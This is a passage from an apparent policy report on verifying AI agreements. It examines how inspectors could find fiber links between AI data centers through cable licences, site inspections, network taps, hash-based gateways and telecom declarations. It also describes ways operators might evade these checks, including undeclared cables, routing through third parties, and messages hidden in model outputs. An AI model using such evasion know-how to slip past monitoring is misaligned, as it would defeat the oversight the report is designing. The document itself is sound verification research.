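Cable owners also have a reason to tell people where their submarine cables are. The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) lists fishing, shipping and undersea weather as the most common threats, and nautical charts mark many cables so that ships keep anchors and nets away from them. The 811 system similarly protects buried cables on land, but its records are rarely public.

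Submarine cables come ashore at manholes near the beach. They used to end at nearby landing stations, where terminal equipment turned the light into electrical signals. They now increasingly end at data centers far inland, according to Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026). An inspector watching the coast would therefore find the cable, but the equipment that determines its capacity might be inside the AI site.

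Short cables leave less evidence. A cable across a lake or narrow strait needs no repeaters, and a barge can lay it.

### American landing licenses

A company needs a license from the FCC to land a cable from abroad in the United States. In July 2025, the FCC counted 91 licensed systems with about 147 licensees, and it expects about ten applications for new cables a year. An inspector could read every application, which would be impossible with permits for digging on land.

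The applications are also more informative. The rules adopted in 2025 require applicants to state the length, number of fiber pairs and design capacity of each segment, and to list any branching units (seabed junctions where a cable splits). Applicants must also give the planned service date and identify anyone who holds 10% or more of the applicant. They must file the route and the location of the terminal equipment no later than 90 days before construction. The FCC publishes the city where a cable lands but keeps the exact coordinates confidential.

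Even so, the FCC's records have gaps. It suspects that some licensed cables never entered service and that some licensees no longer exist.

### Annual capacity reports

License holders and telecom carriers also report their capacity on submarine cables every year. The 2025 rules distinguish three figures:

- Available capacity is what the cable can carry with the equipment now attached.
- Planned capacity is what the company intends to have two years later.
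- Design capacity is the theoretical maximum with any equipment.

An inspector could infer from a large gap between the first and last that there is a lot of room for an upgrade. No regular public filing covers this for fiber on land.

In the FCC's *2022 Circuit Capacity Data For U.S.-International Submarine Cables*, the capacity figures for 57 of the 64 listed cables are confidential, including all 12 in the Atlantic region. The only public figure for MAREA, a cable between Virginia and Spain, is 178 Tbit/s for 2021.

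The old system allowed a useful cross-check, because each cable's operator reported the cable's total capacity and each company with a share reported how much it owned. For 2022, the two totals almost matched in the Atlantic region, but the owners' reports fell short by 31 Tbit/s in the Pacific and 131 Tbit/s in the Americas. These gaps may have innocent explanations, but the second is more than twice the capacity of the medium link described earlier. In its 2025 rules, the FCC abolished the operators' report as redundant, so it will now have to calculate each cable's total by adding up the owners' reports.

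In return, the FCC gets better information about individual fibers. Companies that file must report whether they sold, leased or bought a fiber pair, or part of a fiber's spectrum. They must also name the cable, the landing points and whoever manages the fiber. If the buyer and seller are both required to file, the FCC should be able to notice when one of them doesn't. Companies don't have to report each pair's capacity separately.

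These requirements took effect on July 8, 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026). That was too late for the reports due in March 2026, so the first reports with the new information should arrive in March 2027.

A second order, in June 2026, addressed companies that lease dark fiber in a cable and attach their own terminal equipment. The US security agencies that review cable licenses had warned that such companies could have "connectivity comparable to operating their own communications cable" without needing a license. The agencies were worried about foreign adversaries, but an AI company could use leased fiber in the same way. Owners and operators of terminal equipment now come under a blanket license and must file capacity reports, according to Mondaq's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing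 Requirements, Seeks Comment On Additional Measures* (2026).

It is too early to know how well this will work. The FCC planned a one-time survey of who owns terminal equipment, but INCOMPAS (2026), a telecom trade association, noted in August that it had not yet happened. Some of the second order's rules also still needed approval from the White House budget office in July.

An annual report is also slow. It describes the cable as of December 31 and is due the following March, so equipment installed in early January might not appear for almost 15 months. Equipment removed before the end of the year might never appear. The FCC can share confidential reports with certain US agencies, but an international inspector would need a new legal right to see them.

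### Britain publishes more about the route

In England, a cable needs a marine licence for the stretch within 12 nautical miles of the coast. The Marine Management Organisation, which issues these licences, keeps a public register of applications, often with detailed maps and environmental studies. Britain does not appear to require annual capacity reports like the FCC's. For a new cable between England and the United States, an inspector could get the route near the English shore from the British file and the number of fiber pairs from the American one.

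International law gives coastal states much less control farther from shore. On the high seas, countries may generally lay cables without another state's permission.

### Public maps and registries

The best-known public map comes from TeleGeography, a telecom research company. It shows about 600 cable systems, with their landing points, owners, lengths and service dates. Much of the information comes from cable companies and their announcements, and the routes shown are simplified. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group that also has government members, keeps a more detailed database, mainly for its members.

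Neither map is an official register that every owner must join, and no treaty body appears to record who holds each fiber pair or how much capacity is in use. A cable shown on these maps almost certainly exists, but one whose owner wanted to keep it secret may not appear.

### Could a company train a model across an ocean?

Epoch AI notes that MAREA's 200 Tbit/s is a thirtieth of the 6 Pbit/s link in its training scenario, mainly because power limits how many fiber pairs an ocean cable can have. Each pair needs its own amplifiers in every repeater, and the shore equipment can send only so much electricity through a cable thousands of kilometers long. MAREA has eight pairs, and the biggest new ocean cables typically have 16 to 24.

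No official ranking of cables by capacity appears to exist. Among long cables with published capacities, Meta's Candle, a 24-fiber-pair system in East and Southeast Asia, is one of the largest under development in 2026. Meta expects it to carry 570 Tbit/s when it enters service in 2028. Anjana, which Meta has already laid between South Carolina and Spain, has a design capacity of about 480 Tbit/s.

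Matching Epoch AI's 6 Pbit/s link would take 11 cables like Candle. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026) cites a TeleGeography estimate of 1,835 Tbit/s for all international internet bandwidth in 2025. That is less than a third of the link's capacity, though the estimate probably leaves out much of the cloud companies' private capacity.

An operator could still do a lot with less capacity. The table gives the time to send one full gradient. It excludes the light's travel time, which is about 33 milliseconds across the Atlantic.

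| Connection | Capacity | 2-trillion-parameter model | 72-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair in MAREA | 25 Tbit/s | 1.3 seconds | 46 seconds |
| All of MAREA | 200 Tbit/s | 0.16 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| All of Candle | 570 Tbit/s | 0.06 seconds | 2 seconds |

Suppose two equal sites need 4.8 seconds to process each batch together, and their chips sit idle while the sites exchange data. With one MAREA pair, they would train the smaller model more than 50% faster than one site alone. With all of MAREA, they would train the larger model slightly slower than one site alone, so there would be no point in connecting them. With a cable like Candle, they would train the larger model about 40% faster than one site alone, but the operator would need the whole cable.

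Training across an ocean is much easier when sites exchange data less often, as INTELLECT-1's volunteers showed with a small model. If this also works for the larger model in the table, and the sites train for 100 steps between exchanges, a single MAREA fiber pair would slow training by only about 10%.

The capacity limit applies to long cables, and short ones can have many more fibers. The FCC's published total for the Americas rose by 1.85 Pbit/s in 2019, more than the combined capacity of all the Atlantic cables in 2022. Crosslake Fibre, which runs under Lake Ontario, is one of three cables that first appear in the table that year. Its capacity is confidential, but a short cable with many fiber pairs is the most likely explanation for most of the increase. Two AI sites on opposite shores of a lake could have a link with far more capacity than any across the Atlantic.

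### A cable two years before it opens

MViSTA, a planned cable linking Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Thailand, shows how much can be public before construction. IEEE ComSoc's *MViSTA Subsea Cable Project to Select NEC or ASN* (2026) cites an October 22, 2026, Reuters report that the cable would be 2,500 km long, have 16 fiber pairs and enter service in late 2028. The Reuters report named the shareholders and the company that would lay the cable. The two candidates to build it, Japan's NEC and France's Alcatel Submarine Networks, were also public, though the developers had not yet chosen between them. The American builder SubCom had declined to bid because it was too busy, and the developers had excluded Chinese suppliers.

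Even the connection with AI was public. Stavian, one of the developers, plans to link the cable to a data center campus in southern Vietnam for cloud and AI companies. A September announcement listed targets for the campus of 300 MW by 2030 and up to 200 Tbit/s of international capacity.

The report omitted the cable's capacity, which would be about 400 Tbit/s at MAREA's 25 Tbit/s per fiber pair. The future users were also unknown, perhaps even to the developers, because a consultancy was still looking for customers. An inspector would have had about two years' warning of the cable, but might get no warning if an AI company leased a fiber pair after the cable opened.

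An evader with a choice would build on land, because each fiber pair costs roughly 20 times as much per km at sea. MViSTA's $400 million budget comes to $160,000 per km for 16 pairs, while Epoch AI's land route would cost about $60,000 per km for 120 pairs.

### What stays hidden

The biggest gap is the use of publicly known cables. Cloud and other content companies account for a larger share of used bandwidth across the Atlantic than on any other major route, according to TeleGeography's *Digital Atlantic* (2024). They routinely buy capacity to connect their own data centers. One of them could start training over a fiber pair it has held for years without signing a new contract. In 2022, two-thirds of the Atlantic capacity that companies reported to the FCC was not yet in use.

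The holder's name may also be unfamiliar. GU Holdings, for example, is a Google subsidiary. It filed nine of the 64 operator reports for 2022, more than any other filer. Buyers can resell fiber or parts of its spectrum, and the FCC acknowledges that one fiber may have terminal equipment from several companies.

A branch added later is easier to find because it needs another ship and another landing. Builders sometimes install spare branching units for such additions, so an inspector should treat each one as a possible future connection. If the cable reaches the United States, adding a landing point would normally require a change to its license. If it doesn't, the evidence would be in other countries' files.

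Military cables may never appear in civilian records. Starting in the 1950s, the US Navy laid cables to a network of underwater microphones for tracking submarines and kept their purpose secret until 1991. Those cables carried very little data by today's standards, but they show that a government can keep undersea work secret for decades. Hiding a cable between two countries would normally take both governments' cooperation.

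Finally, two countries with a land border don't need a submarine cable. The FCC's list includes a cable to Mexico at Laredo, Texas, where the Rio Grande forms the border. Its publicly reported capacity was 300 Gbit/s in 2022. Farther west, where the border runs through desert, a company could bury a cable with thousands of times that capacity, and it would not appear in the submarine reports.

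## What can inspectors establish at the data center?

Both ends of a fiber link have to enter a building, whatever route the link takes. If an agreement covers 50 declared sites, an operator could connect any of 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, but inspectors have only 50 perimeters to check. Adding a 51st site would create 50 more possible pairs but only one more perimeter. A link between two declared sites crosses both perimeters, so inspectors could find it at either end without knowing its route.

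This argument assumes that fiber is the only practical way to move so much data. Microwave is too slow for large models, and accidental leaks are far slower. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) reviews ways to get data out of a computer that has no network connection. One of the fastest uses radio signals from the computer's memory, which carried about 1,000 bits per second over 3 meters in a laboratory. At that rate, a full gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take about 1,000 years. Storage drives are a more serious exception because the same gradient is 4 terabytes, which fits on one drive. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch what people carry in and out.

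### An inspection of site A

Suppose the operator of site A has declared two carriers' cables for customer traffic and a 432-strand cable to site B with one fiber pair in use.

Inspectors first walk around the outer walls, the basement and the roof to check that each room and opening is where the operator's drawings show it. A laser scanner can record the shape of a room to within about a centimeter, so the next team can compare its own measurements. If everything matches, the visible structure is as declared, but ducts under a concrete floor could still be missing from the drawings.

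Next, the inspectors look for every place where a cable could enter. Large data centers usually bring fiber in through at least two underground entrances on different sides of the building, so that one digger can't cut every cable. The inspectors also have to check the openings for power and water, because a fiber cable can be thinner than a finger. Ground-penetrating radar can find many buried ducts near the walls, though it works poorly in wet clay.

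Inspectors count the ducts and fiber strands at each entrance. The number of strands is usually printed on the cable's jacket, and a technician can open a splice enclosure to check it. Empty ducts also matter because cables could be added to them. Eight empty 1.25-inch ducts could take eight 864-strand cables, or 6,912 strands, enough for 28 of the large links described earlier.

The inspectors then follow each cable to the meet-me room, where it ends at a panel of numbered ports. Short patch cords connect the ports to equipment, and the inspectors compare the cords with the building's cross-connect records. A cable that bypasses this room and goes straight to the operator's network equipment may be lawful, but the operator should have declared it. To check strands that are supposed to be dark, the inspectors can use a clip-on detector, which bends the glass slightly and picks up any light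 that escapes.

A technician measures a strand's length by sending light pulses down it, as in a carrier's acceptance test. The reflection from the far end of a 64 km fiber comes back after about 640 microseconds. At one minute per strand, testing the whole cable would take a little over seven hours. The test usually can't measure anything beyond an amplifier hut, because most amplifiers block light traveling backward. It also gives only a length, and a fiber of that length could end in many places.

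Inspectors can get better evidence with a team at each site. One team sends light into a strand at site A while the other watches the strands at site B. If the light arrives, a continuous fiber connects the sites. If no light arrives, that is weaker evidence that the sites aren't connected, because someone could have disconnected the strand before the visit.

Finally, the inspectors seal the unused ducts and panels, or point cameras at them.

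| Step | What a clean result shows | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Compare drawings | The visible layout matches the declaration | Until the next building work |
| Find cable entries | The operator has declared every opening that inspectors could find | Until someone makes another, perhaps within days |
| Count ducts and strands | The most fiber the operator could use without more installation | Until a crew pulls in a cable, perhaps within a day |
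| Trace cables in the meet-me room | Which equipment each strand serves | Minutes, since a technician can move a patch cord |
| Measure with light | The length of each strand, and whether it reaches site B | Until someone reconnects a strand |
| Seal or film unused entries | Nobody has used them since the last visit | As long as the seals and recordings are intact |

The results that come closest to showing how the operator uses its fiber go out of date fastest, but seals make them last longer. If inspectors test the cable's other 430 strands and then seal the panel where they end, that day's measurements can remain good evidence until the next visit. The seals provide no evidence about an entrance that the inspectors never found.

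### How nuclear inspectors check a building

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does something similar, called design information verification. Governments give the agency plans of their civilian nuclear plants, and inspectors compare the plans with the buildings during and after construction. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, inspectors used laser scans to help check pipes in rooms that people could not easily enter once the plant was running.

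Timing would matter just as much at a data center, because the ducts under a building may be visible for only a few weeks before a crew pours concrete over them. An inspector who arrives with the first AI chips would be too late to see them.

The IAEA and Iran have disagreed about when a government must submit plans for a nuclear facility. The IAEA's older rule let governments wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while a newer one requires plans as soon as a government decides to build. When Iran disclosed its Fordow enrichment plant in 2009, construction was already well advanced. Iran argued that the older rule applied, and the IAEA disagreed. An agreement on AI sites would need a deadline tied to construction, and existing sites would need a more intrusive first inspection.

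The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors can also measure the plant's uranium or plutonium, which gives them a second chance to notice a diversion if they miss a pipe. Sending a gradient to another site leaves every chip and the original data in place, so an inventory would not reveal the transfer.

### Network taps

Once inspectors know every fiber that leaves a building, they can attach taps. A passive tap uses fused glass to divert perhaps 5% or 10% of the light to the inspectors' equipment and lets the rest continue. An active tap receives the data and retransmits it, which adds a delay but can erase messages hidden in the timing or addressing of the traffic. Cankaya prefers active taps at the edge of the data center and passive ones on the much busier connections between chips.

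Neither kind needs to show inspectors the content. The tap calculates a hash, a short number that would change if even one bit of the data changed, and signs it to prove where it came from. The operator keeps the original data, and the inspectors keep the hashes.

Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure computer cluster. The cluster checks whether the data fits the operator's declared work and gives the inspectors only the result. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site has.

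### Where the 0.01% estimate comes from

Cankaya estimates that taps for all traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of what the data center costs. In the estimate, 256 Nvidia chips running a chatbot produce about 385,000 tokens per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once it is packaged for delivery, so the chips send about 0.77 Gbit/s. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gbit/s.

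Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, which gives 60 Tbit/s. The main parts would be 150 programmable chips to calculate the hashes and 300 transceivers:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus 1 site cost $9.3 billion. The taps would cost 0.0095% of that.

The figure covers only parts, not the physical security needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. That security could easily cost more than the parts. Ten guards and inspectors at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million a year. Cankaya had no data on the traffic that crosses the edge of an AI site, so the factor of 100 is a guess.

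### What happens with a lawful link of many Tbit/s?

A site that only runs a chatbot would probably fit well within that allowance, but one lawful link like Internet2's, at 57.6 Tbit/s, would use almost all of it. The table applies the prices used by Cankaya and colleagues to three amounts of traffic. The last column is the cost of storing one full day of outgoing data on hard drives, at €500 for 28 terabytes.

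| Outgoing traffic | Tap parts | Share of a $9.3 billion site | Drives for one day of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 Tbit/s | About $10,000 | 0.0001% | €120,000 |
| 57.6 Tbit/s | $850,000 | 0.009% | €11 million |
| 6 Pbit/s | $89 million | 1% | €1.2 billion |

Even a large link raises the estimated cost of the taps to only about 1%, which is still in the range that Cankaya considers acceptable. This estimate assumes short-range transceivers at $450 each. Taps on the long-distance fiber itself would need coherent transceivers at roughly $5,000 each. If the number of transceivers stayed the same, taps for the large link would then cost about $225 million, or 2.4%.

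Storage is a much bigger problem. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-chip site could store a year of chatbot traffic for about €22.5 million. A 57.6 Tbit/s link running at full capacity would fill that much storage in two days. Even if the link averaged 10% of its capacity, storing a year of data would take about €400 million worth of drives. The operator could delete data after the inspectors had checked it, but the inspectors would then have to choose their samples quickly.

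The operator might instead recreate a gradient by running the same training step again. The result would have to match the original bit for bit, because even a tiny rounding difference would change the hash. Cankaya considers this possible but speculative for traffic between chips.

A reader of Cankaya's later draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, asked whether the system would require a ban on training across several data centers. Cankaya called this a tricky edge case, partly because of the huge amount of data. The suggested solution is to put a passive splitter on every fiber and record a random selection, so that the operator can't predict which link the inspectors will sample or when. Cankaya's earlier note estimates that a similar sampler for 256 fibers inside a data center would cost about $25,000. A long-distance version would cost more because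 the equipment would have to separate the dozens of wavelengths that each fiber can carry.

Microsoft designed its Fairwater network for training across sites. This is hard to reconcile with Cankaya, who also expected larger data centers to make such training mostly unnecessary. Any tap system would need to handle the links between sites from the beginning.

### Fingerprinting without a chip that both sides trust

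A tap built by the inspectors might secretly send them the operator's data, while one built by the operator might ignore some of the traffic. Opening the tap's chip to look for hidden functions would not rule them out, because some changes are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

The 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust. Their gateway handles outgoing traffic in four main steps:

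1. Each side supplies a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The gateway uses the combined numbers to overwrite parts of the addressing information where someone could hide a message. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in the timing.
3. A chip that the inspectors trust calculates hashes of the content.
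4. The hashes leave through a fiber with a glass splitter, which gives the operator a copy. The operator has the original data, so it can calculate the same hashes and confirm that the inspectors received nothing else.

Both sides can inspect the splitter, since it is only glass and has no electronics. Each side uses splitters to check the other's processors.

An operator could still hide messages in a model's output, because AI models choose their words partly at random and those choices can be used to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a 200,000-chip site could send about 40 Mbit/s this way in the worst case, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Jointly training a large model would be much harder, because a full gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model would take more than nine days to send. But a gradient for a 12-billion-parameter model, with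 each number rounded to 4 bits, would take only 20 minutes, so the gateway might not stop two sites from jointly training a small model.

The design doesn't limit hidden messages coming into the data center. This matters less for a link between two monitored sites, because the data has to leave one of them first.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 Mbit/s. An ordinary 100 Gbit/s link is more than 2,500 times faster. They have not built the hardware, but many of the parts exist. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have made prototypes of physical taps for AI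 verification.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler method, which counts the data without calculating hashes. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while a chatbot averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Training with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, and exchanging updates every 500 steps reduced the total data from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes would still take about 28 hours.

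This is good evidence that a strict limit can stop training between machines that are supposed to run only finished models. The limit would be far too low for declared sites with lawful training links. The prototype also relied on monitoring software on the operator's own servers, so a real system would need a more trustworthy meter.

### Commercial and military secrets

Companies will object to letting foreign inspectors into their most valuable buildings. But inspectors looking for cables mostly need to see the outer walls, the cable entrances and the meet-me room. They don't need to open servers or read screens. Nuclear inspections have a procedure called managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check.

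The drawings are sensitive too, because a complete list of cable entrances would help a saboteur. The IAEA can agree to examine especially sensitive plans on the government's premises without taking copies. The same arrangement would work for cable plans, since inspectors mainly need them during a visit.

Hashes can also reveal short messages, because someone who suspects that a model produced a particular phrase can hash it and check for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could test the likely sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month, so they recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

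Military sites are harder to inspect because a government may refuse all access, even if the equipment is covered. An agreement could exempt these sites, but it would then need to strictly limit the fiber between exempt and declared sites. Otherwise, an exempt site could join the training run or pass data between two declared sites, and inspectors could not check whether it had.

### Shared buildings and large campuses

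Many companies rent space in colocation buildings, where inspectors may have no right to examine other tenants' equipment. Inspectors could instead treat the AI company's locked cage as the site. Cables usually leave a cage through overhead trays or under a raised floor, where they are easier to see than in the ground, and the building's owner can show where each one ends. If the AI company controls another cage under a different name, inspectors should find the cable between the two cages this way, but they won't necessarily learn who the second cage's real tenant is.

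On a campus, inspectors have to decide whether a site ends at the fence or at each building's walls. Suppose a campus measures 2 km on each side and contains six data center buildings, each 300 m long and 100 m wide. The fence is 8 km long, and a cable could pass under it anywhere, while each building has only 800 m of outer wall. But if every building counted as a separate site, inspectors would have to deal with lawful links of enormous capacity between neighboring buildings, like Microsoft's "one petabit network" near Atlanta.

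One solution is to count all the chips on a campus as one site but look for cables at the walls of each building. Inspectors could ignore cables that end in another building on the same campus, but would have to account for the rest. With 50 such campuses, they would have 300 buildings to check. That is a lot of work, but less than checking all 44,850 possible pairs of those buildings.

### Cables added between visits

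An operator could pass an inspection and add a cable the following week. Short-notice visits help because some evidence takes a long time to remove. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, normally lets them visit a location with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection. In two hours, an operator could unplug a rack of transceivers but would struggle to remove a buried cable and repair the wall. The chance of catching a new cable depends on how often inspectors visit and how well they search.

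Occasional visits may not be enough for a system that relies on taps. *A system overview* calls for continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the taps' cabling, and everyone who enters or leaves. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals and optical parts. The draft leaves some basic questions open, including how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

The people who install the cable are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programs as a separate layer of verification that governments could set up without new technology. The main uncertainty it identifies is that the programs' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A new cable entrance would probably involve a construction crew and a splicing technician as well as the operator's network staff, while adding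 transceivers might involve only one or two trusted employees.

### Traffic through a lawful third party

Sites A and B could each have a large, declared link to the same cloud company, which passes data between them. Inspectors could find every cable at both sites and still see nothing wrong.

Measuring the total data leaving each site would help, because inspectors wouldn't need to know where it was going. But a limit based on ordinary chatbot traffic would still allow some joint training. At 600 Gbit/s, site A could send a full gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model in 53 seconds. With 100 steps between exchanges, as in the earlier examples, these transfers would slow training by only about 11%.

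If both sites had taps, inspectors could compare hashes of the data leaving one site with hashes of the data arriving at the other. This would work only if the third party passed the data on unchanged, because re-encrypting it, or even dividing it differently, would produce new hashes.

Checking what the data is before it leaves site A would be better. The operator would have to explain each sampled record to the secure cluster, and a gradient would not match a claim that the record was a chatbot's answer. The operator might instead call the gradient a model backup, which would be about the same size. The cluster could test that claim by comparing the data with the model's declared versions.

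Without taps, inspections at the two sites would be very weak evidence against this kind of link. The inspectors would need the third party's records of the traffic it carried between its customers, or at least of how much capacity it sold each one.

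## What would telecom operators have to declare?

A government could require every company that supplies or owns a connection at a declared site to report it, which would give inspectors a third party's records. Existing telecom filings don't provide this. No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to include such a requirement, although seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations and five include whistleblower protections. The design below is therefore an original, untested sketch, and its thresholds and deadlines are only starting points.

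### Who reports, and when

The duty would cover any connection with an end at a declared site.

| Who reports | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator, including a cloud company with its own network | Every cable, strand and long-distance transceiver | 30 days before adding fiber, 7 days after changing equipment |
| Fiber owner (carrier, utility, railroad or city) | Any strand it leases or sells, lit or dark | 30 days before handing it over |
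| Customer that resells strands | The new user | Before the transfer |
| Carrier selling lit service | Services totaling 100 Gbit/s or more for one customer at one site | 7 days after a change |
| Seller of optical equipment | Buyer, serial numbers and delivery address | Every quarter |
| Construction or splicing contractor | Fiber work at the site | Before work starts |

Operators would have to declare dark fiber in any quantity, because two strands can carry more than 50 Tbit/s. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for Schedule 1, its most dangerous category of chemicals. American companies must report imports and exports of "any amount" of these chemicals, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that collects US declarations.

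For lit services, operators would have to report links of 100 Gbit/s or more, and links of 1 Tbit/s or more would get a closer look. The tenfold gap comes from the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* guidance, which sets the thresholds for declaring Schedule 2 chemicals at one tenth of those for inspection. At 1 Tbit/s, sending a full gradient for a 2-trillion-parameter model takes 32 seconds. If the sites exchanged data every 100 steps and each step took 4.8 seconds, that would slow training by about 7%. At 100 Gbit/s, the slowdown would be 67%. A developer could still stay below the reporting threshold by training a smaller model or exchanging data less often.

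A site operator could also split its purchases. Ten carriers could each sell it 90 Gbit/s, and none would have to report. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the template for the Additional Protocol, addresses the same problem in nuclear safeguards. It requires governments to report certain uranium exports above ten tons, including smaller shipments to the same country that together exceed ten tons in a year. The site operator would similarly have to report its total from all carriers. But if it lied, no carrier's report would contradict it, so inspectors would need the power to ask carriers about smaller services too.

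The deadlines for nuclear declarations would be too slow for fiber, because an operator can add wavelengths in an afternoon. Under the Additional Protocol, governments update most of their information once a year, by May 15, and report exports of listed equipment every quarter. They must also say so if nothing has changed, a rule worth copying. If site operators had to file a full statement every quarter, even when nothing had changed, a missing statement would always be a breach.

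### One link on paper

Suppose the company that owns sites A and B leases 24 strands from a regional carrier and lights one pair for backups. The operator of site A might file this declaration, in which all the details are invented:

| Field | Entry | Who else reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Link number | 0417 | Everyone involved with the link |
| First end | Site A, meet-me room 1, panel 12 | Fiber owner, splicing contractor |
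| Second end | Site B, meet-me room 2, panel 4 | Fiber owner, site B |
| Strands held | 24 | Fiber owner, site B |
| Strands lit | 2 | Site B |
| Equipment at this end | Four 400 Gbit/s transceivers, with serial numbers | Seller |
| Maximum capacity now | 1.6 Tbit/s each way | Site B |
| Maximum with all strands equipped | 614 Tbit/s each way | Nobody |
| Customer and parent company | The AI company | Fiber owner |
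| Use | Backups | Nobody |
| Last change | Lit one pair on March 3, 2028 | Site B |

"Maximum capacity now" is the number of installed transceivers multiplied by their highest speed, even if the operator runs them more slowly. The next figure is the capacity the link could reach without new fiber, assuming 12 fiber pairs at 51.2 Tbit/s each. The fiber owner couldn't confirm either number.

The national authority would issue the link number before any work began, and everyone would use it in their reports. The form leaves out the route, which the fiber owner would keep in its splice records. Inspectors could see those records if they had a reason to.

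### Comparing the declarations

The most useful comparison is between the fiber owner's declaration and the site operator's. If the owner reports 24 strands into site A and the operator reports two, inspectors know which panel to open. This works only if the owner knows where the strands end and who uses them, so customers that resell strands have to report too.

Comparing sellers' reports with buyers' declarations could reveal missing equipment. Suppose sellers report delivering 2,000 coherent transceivers to a company, which declares 1,700 installed and 172 in storage. The missing 128 are enough to fill one fiber pair that carries 64 wavelengths. The Additional Protocol uses a similar comparison for nuclear equipment. The exporting government reports the item, quantity and intended location, and the importing government has 60 days to confirm the details if the IAEA asks.

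But paper records of equipment are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness. It describes an indictment this year of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Inspectors of transceivers should therefore plug in a random sample of the spares and read the serial numbers electronically.

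Inspectors can also compare the forms filed for the two ends of a link. If one form lists four transceivers at site A and the other lists forty at site B, the difference would need an explanation. But this check has little value when one company runs both sites, because it can make the two forms agree.

| Violation | Fiber owner or carrier against operator | Seller against buyer | One end against the other |
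|---|---|---|---|
| New route the operator owns | No, though a contractor's report may reveal it | Only if equipment is missing from the buyer's account | Only if different companies run the sites |
| Leased strands | Yes, if the owner knows the real user | Same | Same |
| Upgrade of a declared link | Only for lit service | Same | Same |
| Path through a third party | Partly, by combining reports | Rarely | No |

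When two sites connect through a third party, each separate declaration could be true. Suppose a cloud company reports 20 Tbit/s to site A and 12 Tbit/s to site B. At most 12 Tbit/s can pass between the sites through its network, enough to send the 2-trillion-parameter gradient in under three seconds. Ordinary customer traffic might use all of that capacity, so inspectors could use the figure only to decide where to ask for traffic records. It would help to have a power like the one in the Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA ask about a place outside a nuclear site if it thinks the activities there might be functionally related to the site.

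These comparisons are weakest when a company builds its own route or upgrades its own link with equipment it already has, because that company would submit almost every relevant form.

### Most chemical declarations don't match

For decades, exporting and importing governments have both reported chemical transfers under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares their reports. For 2023, the OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) cites a similar rate, 71%, for 2019.

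Most of the known causes of discrepancies are mundane. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), officials mix up kilograms and tonnes, or read "1,500 tonnes" as 1.5 tonnes. An exporter may declare a December shipment in one year and the importer may declare it in the next. Some governments also name a country that the chemical only passed through.

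Different national thresholds cause more mismatches. The United Kingdom has no minimum quantity for declaring these chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Its records are therefore fuller, but a trading partner with a minimum may not record the same shipment. For fiber, a common threshold would be more useful than very strict thresholds in a few countries.

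Declarations of Schedule 1 transfers match far better. Both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiving government declared the other. These shipments are rare, and governments must notify the OPCW of each one in advance instead of just adding it to an annual total. That is the main reason to give every fiber link its own number and report it separately.

The mismatch rate would determine how much work inspectors had. If 100 declared sites had 20 reportable connections each, a 70% mismatch rate would produce about 1,400 queries, while a rate of one in 29 would produce about 70. The rate for fiber would probably fall in between, because reports would be more frequent than for Schedule 1 chemicals but would describe connections that stay in one place.

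### How inspectors found incomplete reports

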